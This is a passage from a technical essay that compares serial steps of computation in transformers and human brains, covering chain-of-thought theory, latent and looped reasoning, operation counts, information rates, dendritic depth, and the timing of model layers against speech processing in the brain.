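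Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, often find mechanisms that span several layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers in which one builds directly on the other's output, sometimes with many layers in between. A model would have to work this way if it found Texas first and Austin second, using at least one layer for each look-up.

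The evidence that models do this for factual questions is weaker. Csordás and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B by replacing a single token's stream with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. If a later step had to wait for an earlier one, the tokens needed for the later step should stay important until a higher layer. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens remained equally important until about the middle of the model, with no sign of such a delay. The pattern was less clear for a two-step factual question, but the second half of the model again contributed little.

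These results don't rule out look-ups in successive layers. The first half of Llama 3.1 8B has 16 layers, more than enough for two or three steps in a row. If a second look-up happens only one or two layers above the first, a score averaged over all the layers could easily miss it.

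## The generated token

A language model has a fixed number of layers, but it can write more tokens for a harder problem. Only a written token carries a result from a late layer back to the first layer. T tokens in a model with L layers therefore allow a chain of up to T · L layers, and the model can extend the chain until its context window is full. For this reason, theorists who study chain of thought usually count one token as one step.

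### The limits of a single pass

Theorists describe what a single pass can compute with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits can solve it under three restrictions:

- The depth of the circuit stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- The gates compute NOT, AND, OR or majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can have any number of inputs.

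Adding a long list of whole numbers is in TC⁰. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which doesn't even include deciding whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

Earlier work had placed constant-depth transformers in TC⁰, but it assumed that the model adds up a list of numbers exactly and rounds only at the end. Real chips round after every addition. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that TC⁰ is still the limit when each addition is rounded, for fixed-point numbers of about log n bits, where n is the length of the input. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, which is closer to practice, the limit falls to AC⁰. They left open whether TC⁰ is still the limit for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with log n.

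### The power of T tokens

With T tokens of chain of thought, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit of about T two-input gates can compute. Li and colleagues prove this by having the model work through the circuit one gate at a time:

1. They number the gates so that each gate comes after the ones it depends on.
2. The position information of each token specifies the type of the next gate and where in the text its two inputs are.
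3. Attention fetches the two inputs.
4. The MLP computes the gate's output.
5. The model writes the output as a token, and later gates can use it.

Each gate takes the same few layers, even if the circuit is a single chain of T gates. Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

Simulating one small gate per token wastes most of the model's capacity. Li and colleagues also prove that if a transformer's width can grow as a power of n and its numbers have about log n bits, then with T tokens it can solve exactly the problems solved by circuits with about T gates, where each gate may solve any problem in TC⁰. In theory, a token is therefore equivalent to one very large gate. The work per token has no fixed limit, because attention must cover more text as the problem grows, so a token doesn't strictly meet the condition of bounded work.

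Generating a few tokens adds little to what a transformer can compute. If the model writes T yes-or-no tokens, a shallow circuit can try all 2^T possible texts in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written. That is a manageable 1,024 texts for 10 tokens, but about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that, for an input of length n, a number of tokens proportional to log n doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰ or AC⁰.

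The main construction in the previous paper allows different weights for each input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use one transformer for all lengths, with slightly idealised attention and normalisation, and have it imitate an ordinary step-by-step computer. They find that, for an input of length n, a number of tokens proportional to n is enough to solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading its input once. With a polynomial number of tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including the circuit value problem and any other inherently serial problems in that class.

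The tokens must also pass on something the model has computed. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and did no better than when it answered immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, explain why by proving that a transformer of constant depth with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Blank tokens let the model do more work in parallel, but a thousand dots allow no more serial steps than a single pass, even though they can take as long to write as a thousand words of reasoning.

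### Following five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, someone swaps them in pairs, and the model has to say which cup ends up first. With written steps, it can write down the whole row after every swap:

| Positions swapped | Row the model writes |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

Each row of five letters depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the thousandth swap is no harder than the first. If each letter is a token, a thousand swaps take 5,000 tokens. The letters in a row don't depend on each other, so the model could in principle write all five at once. This method therefore requires only 1,000 dependent steps, one per swap.

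Without written steps, the model has to combine the swaps inside a single pass. It can merge them in pairs, as with Mamba's updates. The first two swaps together put the cups from positions 2, 3 and 1 into positions 1, 2 and 3. The last two exchange position 1 with 4 and position 3 with 5. Applying these two rearrangements in order gives D C E B A, so four swaps take two rounds, and 1,024 would take ten. Because the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, a model of constant depth eventually runs out of layers. A method that needs only constant depth probably doesn't exist. In 1986 David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem that two-input circuits can solve in a depth proportional to log n. A constant-depth method would put all those problems in TC⁰, which most theorists don't believe.

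Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each move could rearrange all five objects. Models that wrote down the intermediate arrangements as a chain of thought learned it well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five answers. To check whether the written arrangements helped only by giving the models more information during training, Li and colleagues also trained models to output them without feeding them back in as input. These models did worse than the ones with a chain of thought, so the chain of thought helped partly because later steps could use the results of earlier ones.

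The cups show why shallow models need tokens, but tracking them isn't an inherently serial problem, since ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, without writing intermediate tokens, a transformer with 32 layers can solve any problem of this general type for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers for up to about 440,000, or about four extra layers for each doubling of the length. These figures assume suitable weights, which training may not find, although in their experiments the depth that trained models needed also grew with the logarithm of the input length. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't show that a problem required a long chain of dependent steps, because the model may have written out a thousand steps where a few dozen layers would have been enough.

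### Unequal tokens

A model runs through the same layers for every token, so tokens are more regular than synaptic hops or mental operations, though their content is much less regular. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tokens in a chain of reasoning only make the text fluent, while a few require complex planning.

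Researchers often look for the important tokens by measuring entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p_j is the probability of token j, then

H = −Σ_j p_j · ln p_j

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 50% each. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. For about half the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, meaning the model gave one token a probability of more than 99.8%. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is about that of a coin toss. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning. Those with the lowest were often word endings and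 parts of formulas.

Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with normal training, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Training only on the other four-fifths made performance much worse. If the high-entropy tokens were the real steps, a chain of 1,000 tokens would contain only about 200 steps.

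But many uncertain tokens aren't decisions. A model may assign similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out, and the reasoning continues the same way with either. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens have a planning function.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate three choices that entropy combines. Before writing "Wait, the total is 12", a model chooses whether to use a connecting word, which one to use, and what to say about the total. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connecting words and formatting made up 26 to 41% of the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. In one reasoning model, though, the choice of connecting word gave more than one bit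 of information about the next content word.

A low-entropy token can also take a lot of computation. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is after the computation is done. A model that has correctly multiplied 17 by 24 gives the token 408 a probability close to 1, but only because it did the multiplication. The training results are consistent with this, because reinforcement learning has little to adjust when a token is already almost certain, however much computation produced it.

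Researchers have also deleted part of a finished chain of thought and then asked the model for the answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) tested six models this way and found that choosing which sentences to keep by their entropy, high or low, was no better than choosing at random. When at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems was removed, a random selection preserved 78 to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89% for high-entropy sentences and 40 to 79% for low-entropy ones. For individual tokens, low entropy was a useful guide only in mathematics, where it worked because numbers tend to have low entropy.

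This doesn't show that half of the tokens were unnecessary, because some of the shortened chains still contained the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane found that in their own tests, a quarter to a half of the accuracy came from copying an answer already stated in the text. A step can also be necessary for producing a chain of thought but unnecessary once the chain exists. For example, after the model has written the last row of cups, we can delete all the earlier rows and it will still answer correctly, even though it needed them to write the last row.

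In another experiment, Candussio and colleagues kept only the numbers, 10 to 20% of the tokens, but restored the internal results that the model had computed for them with the full chain in context. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. These results may well have contained information from the deleted tokens.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by restarting the model from earlier points in its reasoning. They took 20 chains of thought for difficult mathematics problems and ran the model 100 times from the start of each sentence. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that carried out a calculation. But when they interrupted the model after each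 sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. A calculation would then have little independent influence on where the reasoning goes, but the model would still have to do it to reach the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues argue for analysing reasoning in sentences, because a sentence coincides with one step of an argument more often than a token does. Their reasoning chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Counting sentences instead of tokens as steps would therefore give the same model about 29 times fewer steps per second.

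### Speculative decoding

Many tokens are so predictable that a much smaller model can guess them, and speculative decoding uses this to write text faster. It works in rounds:

1. A small model drafts a few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The large model takes in all four at once, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software checks the draft from left to right. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software keeps it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q.
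4. At the first token it rejects, the software discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement, with probabilities proportional to p − q for the tokens that the large model favours more than the small one. If it keeps all four, the large model's last prediction supplies a fifth.

This rule ensures that each possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. One pass of the large model now yields between one and five tokens. If the software keeps each drafted token with probability a, given that it kept the ones before, the average is

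1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

For a = 0.8 this is about 3.4 tokens. If the large model has 80 layers and the small one 8, a round takes 4 × 8 + 80 = 112 layers in sequence, or about 33 per token instead of 80. But if the software rejects the first draft token, the same 112 layers produce only one token.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model can process the second token of the draft before it has accepted the first. Each token still depends on the earlier ones, but when the draft is correct, the large model doesn't have to generate them one at a time. The usual count of one full pass per token therefore overstates how much the large model has to do in sequence, at least for predictable text. The size of the overstatement depends on the small model, so the number of accepted tokens doesn't measure how serial the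 reasoning was. For a long calculation that the small model can't do, the large model may still need a pass for nearly every token.

### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models adapt the idea behind image diffusion models. Instead of generating text from left to right, they start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise it over several passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the network as outputting all T tokens in parallel at each step, then taking them as input for the next step. With k passes through L layers, the longest chain has k · L layers instead of T · L. A 32-layer model that generates 1,024 tokens in 32 passes goes through 1,024 layers in sequence, compared with 32,768 if it generated one token per pass.

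For such a model, the natural step is a pass over the whole block. A pass may change hundreds of tokens, and the same token may change several times before the text is finished. In the five cups problem, the model could fill in all the letters of a row at once, but it couldn't fill in all thousand rows at once unless its layers merged the swaps, because each row depends on the one before. A model set to use 32 passes would have to do more of the work in each pass, add passes, or guess. The language model from the second section did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, which suggests that ordinary text often doesn't need one pass per token, but we can't infer much from it about long calculations.

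### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

A late result can also return to an earlier layer without becoming a token. The model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats r times, and two closing layers. Each repetition takes as input both the previous repetition's output and the processed text, and only the last one leads to a token. The number of layers in sequence for one token is

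2 + 4r + 2

With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 132 layers in sequence, although the model has only eight distinct layers. Users can change the number of repetitions, r, after training. A hundred tokens take 2,000 sequential layers with four repetitions and 13,200 with 32, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of this model's serial depth unless we also know r. More repetitions improved its results on school-level mathematics problems, while its score on a set of science questions levelled off sooner. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, the extra depth takes more time because each repetition is another full pass through the block.

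In a looped model, the token is still the only thing that passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Hao and colleagues removed this restriction with a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). While reasoning, the model uses the list of numbers at the top of the stack directly as its next input, instead of choosing a token. After a set number of these latent steps, it returns to writing words.

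Hao and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles that take up to six steps of reasoning, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Coconut gave more correct answers than a written chain of thought and produced far fewer tokens. When they made the model switch to words partway through, they found that a latent step could contain several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain states only one. A latent step and a token each take one pass through the stack, but in these tests a latent step did more reasoning than a token.

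The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds the top layer's output back along with the token. This leaves the total chain at T · L layers but changes the opaque serial depth, which is how much of the chain runs between intermediate results that people can read. Redwood Research counts the entire chain as opaque in this case because, although the model writes a readable token at every step, the hidden state also carries information forward without passing through that token.

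The table compares the designs. L is the number of layers in one pass, and T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Design | Layers in sequence for the whole text | Longest chain between readable results |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | T · L | L |
| Text diffusion with k passes | k · L | L |
| Geiping and colleagues' looped model | T · (4r + 4) | 4r + 4 |
| Coconut with n latent steps | (T + n) · L | (n + 1) · L |
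| Full-bandwidth transformer | T · L | T · L |

The number of gates per layer varies little across standard transformers, so opaque serial depth depends far more on the number of latent steps. According to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in words has an opaque serial depth above 17,000 gates. Gemma 3 1B, with 1,954 gates per pass, would exceed that after nine latent steps.

These formulas give the longest possible chain, but a model may use a much shorter one. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this while training their model. Running it one token at a time would have been too slow, so they processed each text in several parallel passes. In every pass after the first, each position received the previous pass's top-layer output for the previous token, so each additional pass let hidden information travel one token further. If the model had relied on long hidden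 chains, the results should have kept changing for many passes, but they hardly changed after the third. This suggests that the useful hidden chain was only a few tokens long, in a text where the formula allows thousands. However, Wang and colleagues had never trained the model with more than three passes, and it might have learned to use a longer chain if they had.

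## How much work each step does and whether the units convert

A computer might need 10 trillion arithmetic operations to match what a whole brain does in the 10 milliseconds of one synaptic hop. A transformer with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations to write one token. By this measure, one hop involves as much computation as writing about 185 tokens. But the figure for the brain could be a hundred times too high or too low, and much of what the brain does in those 10 milliseconds is unrelated to any one line of thought.

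### Operations per step

Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain estimates how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. The main estimate multiplies three numbers:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A spike arrives at each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.
- Each arriving spike costs 1 to 100 operations. One is enough to add the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage, and 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way the current at a synapse builds up and fades.

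The product ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The firing rates are lower than in many older estimates, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. According to a 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simplest artificial neuron, 10¹⁵ with a moderately realistic model, and 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the channels in a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the whole brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The publisher of Carlsmith's report now warns that some of it may be outdated. Newer neuron counts, at least, would change the result far less than the choice of neuron model does.

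Carlsmith estimates how many operations would be enough to match the brain, not how many the brain performs. Similarly, we can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, even though the steel bridge contains no bricks.

The table uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, spread evenly over time and over 10¹¹ neurons. The transformer is Gemma 3 27B, which uses each of its 27 billion parameters for one multiplication and one addition per token. Gamma rhythms are local, so the figure for a gamma cycle covers only 100,000 neurons, the number in one V1 module. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes these modules.

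| Step | What the figure covers | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic hop | 10 ms, one neuron | 100 |
| Synaptic hop | 10 ms, whole brain | 10¹³ |
| Loop from IT to V4 and back | 20 ms, whole brain | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Gamma cycle | 25 ms, 100,000 neurons | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Theta cycle | 125–400 ms, whole brain | 1–4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Comparison with a remembered digit | 38 ms, whole brain | 4 × 10¹³ |
| ACT-R rule | 50 ms, whole brain | 5 × 10¹³ |
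| Chained mental operation | 100–500 ms, whole brain | 1–5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gate | two numbers | 1 |
| Attention part | one token, short text | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| MLP part | one token | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Transformer layer | one token, short text | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Token | 62 layers and the output stage | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Sentence in a chain of thought | 29 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Text diffusion pass, same size of model | 1,024 tokens | 5.5 × 10¹³ |

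In one 10-millisecond hop, a single neuron performs 100 operations and the whole brain performs 10¹³. A step of reasoning falls somewhere between these figures, because it uses more than one neuron but not the whole brain, which is also keeping the body upright and processing background noise. At Carlsmith's firing rates, only 0.1 to 1% of neurons fire during a hop, and nobody knows what share of those contributes to a given thought.

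The table's operation counts also include idle connections for Gemma but not for the brain. An artificial neuron in Gemma's MLP has 5,376 inputs and takes about 10,800 operations, since the model multiplies every input by its weight, even if the input is close to zero. The figure for a biological neuron, which may have 10,000 synapses, is only 100 operations because Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second.

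The figure for a token leaves out the operations needed to compare it with earlier tokens. In each layer of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 16,000 operations for every earlier token that the layer attends to. That adds 2% to the operations for a token after 1,000 tokens of text and 40% after 128,000. Only ten of the 62 layers attend to the whole text. If all of them did, the comparisons after 128,000 tokens would take more than twice as many operations as everything else.

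When 100 users share one pass, it takes 5.4 × 10¹² operations, but the work per serial step is still 5.4 × 10¹⁰ because each user's text gets only one token longer. A brain also works on several things at once, though for only one person, and its operations are harder to divide among them.

The amount of work a step does is also a poor guide to how serial it is. In Gemma 3 27B, the MLP does about five times as much arithmetic as attention when the text is short, yet attention has the longer chain of gates. A text diffusion pass happens to take about as much work as an ACT-R rule, but we can't infer from this whether they do similar things.

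### Information passed from one step to the next

Another way to compare steps is by how much information they pass on. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 18 bits. The residual stream between two layers of the 27B model consists of 5,376 numbers, or about 86,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

The model also stores about 4 million bits per token in its KV cache across all layers, but only the token's 18 bits go back to the first layer.

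These figures are capacities, and the actual amounts can be much smaller. In the experiment on entropy, four-fifths of the tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote conveyed less than one bit each. But a token that conveys almost no information can still be useful, because later passes don't have to repeat the computation behind it.

In the brain, a spike conveys about 2 bits, according to measurements that Zheng and Meister cite from many species. In theory it could convey more, because the exact time of a spike can carry information. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives the maximum as

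log₂(e / (r · Δt)) bits per spike

where r is the firing rate and Δt is the precision with which other neurons can tell when the spike arrived. For one spike a second and a precision of 3 milliseconds, this is 9.8 bits.

At Carlsmith's firing rates, 100 million to 1 billion neurons fire during a 10-millisecond hop. At 2 bits per spike, they would send 200 million to 2 billion bits, thousands of times as much as one layer of Gemma passes to the next for one token. The brain figure is an overestimate if many neurons send overlapping messages, as they surely do to some extent.

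### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour conveys far less information than this, about 10 bits per second. They count how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second, or about ten characters. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits each key isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text.

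They found similar rates in very different activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in laboratory tasks | about 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
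| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figures for language alone range from 10 bits per second for typing to 45 for reading. Part of that range may come from differences in how well each study could predict the next letter or syllable from the ones before, since better prediction lowers the estimate of how much information the text carries.

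In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that information enters the brain through perception at about the same rate as it leaves through movement. This is his reply to the objection that people think faster than their fingers can move. The best example is a Rubik's cube champion who took in one of the cube's roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds before putting on a blindfold, which makes 11.8 bits a second. Having to memorise the arrangement might have limited the champion's rate, but card memorisers take in information at a similar rate even though they have to remember their deck for five minutes instead of a few seconds.

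Another objection is that the measure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar point about turning a Rubik's cube. The measure includes the choice of which face to turn but not the grip, the muscle coordination or the corrections by touch.

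Jiang also notes that these measurements leave open whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. This matters most for counting steps, because a result can contain very little information even when it takes a lot of thinking to reach. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits a second. In Carlsmith's example from computing, finding the two prime factors of a number only 800 bits long took about 900 years of processor time. The limit of 10 bits per second is on how fast people can take in or express the results of their thinking, and we can't infer from it how much information one mental step passes to the next.

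If we use the figure to convert units anyway, the result is very different from the one we get by counting operations. A chained mental operation of 400 milliseconds would correspond to 4 bits. English text also carries about 4 bits per token if a token is about four characters long, so the operation would equal about one token. By the count of arithmetic operations, it equals about 7,400 tokens.

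### Converting cortical areas into artificial layers

Another way to convert between brain and transformer steps is to count the artificial network layers needed to imitate a cortical area. Beniaguev and colleagues needed five to eight to imitate a pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the cortex. Suppose cells in the other cortical layers need about three each. Using the upper figure of eight for layer 5, a signal that enters an area through layer 4, continues to layers 2 and 3 and leaves through layer 5 would pass through 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 artificial layers. Ten areas in a row would make 140. GPT-3 has 192 attention and MLP parts, so one sweep through the cortex would be about three-quarters as deep as one pass through GPT-3.

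Almost every part of this calculation is doubtful:

- **The number of layers per neuron.** Simpler models can predict some neurons fairly well. Carlsmith lists a simulated pyramidal cell for which a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single layer. For a simulated cell from the upper layers, with lifelike input, one nonlinear function for the whole dendrite achieved more than 90% accuracy. Also, a neuron can't necessarily do everything that the network imitating it can do. As Carlsmith points out, we might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.
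- **The route through an area.** Since most feedforward connections start in the upper layers, the fastest route to the next area may skip the layer 5 cell, which leaves 6 artificial layers per area instead of 14.
- **The time available.** At 10 milliseconds per visual area, each of the 14 layers would get 0.7 milliseconds, far too little for the slow NMDA currents that make the layer 5 cell so hard to imitate.
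- **The number of areas.** The table of response times in monkeys has only five cortical stages from V1 to the front of the inferotemporal cortex. That makes 70 artificial layers, or 30 without the layer 5 cells. Some routes are longer, and loops could add more, but then the total depends on how long the signal keeps circulating.

The calculation also equates layers of the imitation network with transformer layers, which are much deeper. Under the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, most layers of the imitation network take 15 gates in sequence: one to multiply, 13 to add up 4,480 products, and one for the nonlinear function. A layer of the transformer Gemma 3 27B takes 188. Even if the brain did have the equivalent of 140 imitation-network layers, together they would be only about as deep as 11 Gemma layers.

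If we use the imitation network to measure a neuron's depth, we should also use it to measure the neuron's work, instead of taking the work from a simple neuron. Carlsmith calculates that the network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Every whole-brain figure in the table of operations would then be two million times higher.

### Counting neurons and transformers in the same gates

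We could avoid artificial layers by counting gates in both systems. The comparison is fair only if we use the same kinds of gates for both. If we let a neuron add 10,000 inputs in one step but require a transformer to add them in pairs, the brain will look much shallower than it is.

The table compares the number of gates in sequence for one hop with the number for one layer of Gemma 3 1B attending to 512 tokens. The neuron has 10,000 synapses and is modeled in two ways. The simple version only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The version with dendrites divides the synapses evenly among 100 branches, and each branch applies a nonlinear function to its own sum before passing on the result.

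| Gates allowed | Hop, simple neuron | Hop with dendrites | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on two numbers | 16 | 17 | 169 |
| Any function of two 32-bit numbers | 5 | 5 | 73 |
| Simple arithmetic, plus sums of any length | 3 | 5 | 57 |

If each gate does arithmetic on two inputs, the dendrites hardly matter, because most of the depth comes from adding up the inputs. If a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, the dendrites' nonlinear functions add no depth, since a gate can apply them while it adds. But if a gate can sum any number of inputs in one step, the dendrites increase the depth of a hop from 3 to 5. Gates of this last kind suit a neuron best, and they are also the ones for which we need to know the most about dendrites.

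A sequence of ten hops takes 160 or 170 gates by the first rule, 50 by the second, and 30 or 50 by the third. Each is about one layer of Gemma 3 1B or less. This result doesn't depend on the choice of gates, so it is more trustworthy than any single estimate of hops per layer. Those estimates range from about 10 to 19. The result does depend on the neurons being this simple. If each hop were as deep as the seven-layer imitation network, which takes about 108 two-input gates, ten hops would be as deep as six layers.

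Multiplication is a harder case. A transformer routinely multiplies changing numbers, for example when attention compares a query with a key. A neuron that only adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold can't do this in one hop. But Carlsmith describes a collision-avoidance neuron in locusts that seems to multiply two signals within a single cell, using logarithms and addition. If many cortical neurons can multiply, a fair set of gates should count multiplication as one step in both systems. If they can't, the brain may need several hops for something a transformer does in one gate.

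The shape of dendrites limits how much work they can add. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that most of what dendrites compute is nonlinear functions of sums of inputs. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one nonlinear function takes 1,010 operations. With ten branches the total is 1,120, and even with the maximum number of branches it is only about 11 times the simple neuron's.

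This argument doesn't limit depth in the same way. If the inputs joined a single long branch one at a time, with a nonlinear function after each, 1,000 inputs would make a chain of about 1,000 dependent steps. Real dendrites are unlikely to work like that, but the example shows that we need to know how many nonlinear stages lie between a synapse and the cell body, as well as the total number.

The number of serial steps also depends on whether updates over time can be merged. In the integrate-and-fire model, the voltage follows a linear rule between spikes, so a circuit can merge many milliseconds into one update, as with Mamba. NMDA receptors make the rule nonlinear. If this prevents merging, 30 milliseconds of activity in a dendrite would take 30 dependent steps at a resolution of one millisecond and 300 at a tenth of a millisecond. The depth would then depend on what time resolution we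 think matters.

There is little evidence on how much a single neuron computes. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists can hardly measure which synapses on a dendrite are active at a given moment in a living brain, and that some nonlinear effects appear only with particular patterns of input. In recordings from rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies, which suggests that dendrites do a lot on their own but doesn't show what they compute. Beniaguev and colleagues have proposed a more direct test, in which a real layer 5 neuron would be taught a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a single hop can contain a great deal of computation, though Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

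### Model layers and the timing of speech processing

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared layers with brain activity directly. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. They then tested how well each layer's output for a word predicted the activity at each electrode:

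1. They compressed the layer's output for every word to 50 numbers.
2. They trained a linear model to predict the electrode's signal at a fixed delay from the start of the word, and tested it on words it had not been trained on.
3. They repeated this for delays from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds.
4. For each layer, they noted the delay at which the prediction was best.

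The deeper the layer, the later the brain activity it predicted best. For words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's position and the delay at which it best predicted activity was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. It was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 at the temporal pole, two other regions involved in language. There was no clear sequence in the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, close to where the cortex first processes sound. Goldstein and colleagues also found the pattern with Llama 2, which has 32 layers.

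The same order could also arise if early layers mostly represented the previous word, late layers mostly represented the current one, and the layers between gradually blended the two. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the outputs of the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers matched the brain's timing significantly better than the artificial ones. Traditional linguistic descriptions, from speech sounds up to meaning, did not match the brain's timing in the same test.

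This is good evidence that the brain and the models go through some similar stages in a similar order, but it may not show how long the brain takes for one layer. At the temporal pole, the best delay was about 100 milliseconds before the start of the word for layer 1 and about 400 milliseconds after it for layer 48. Dividing those 500 milliseconds by the 47 intervals between layers would give 10.6 milliseconds per layer, almost exactly the time one synaptic hop takes.

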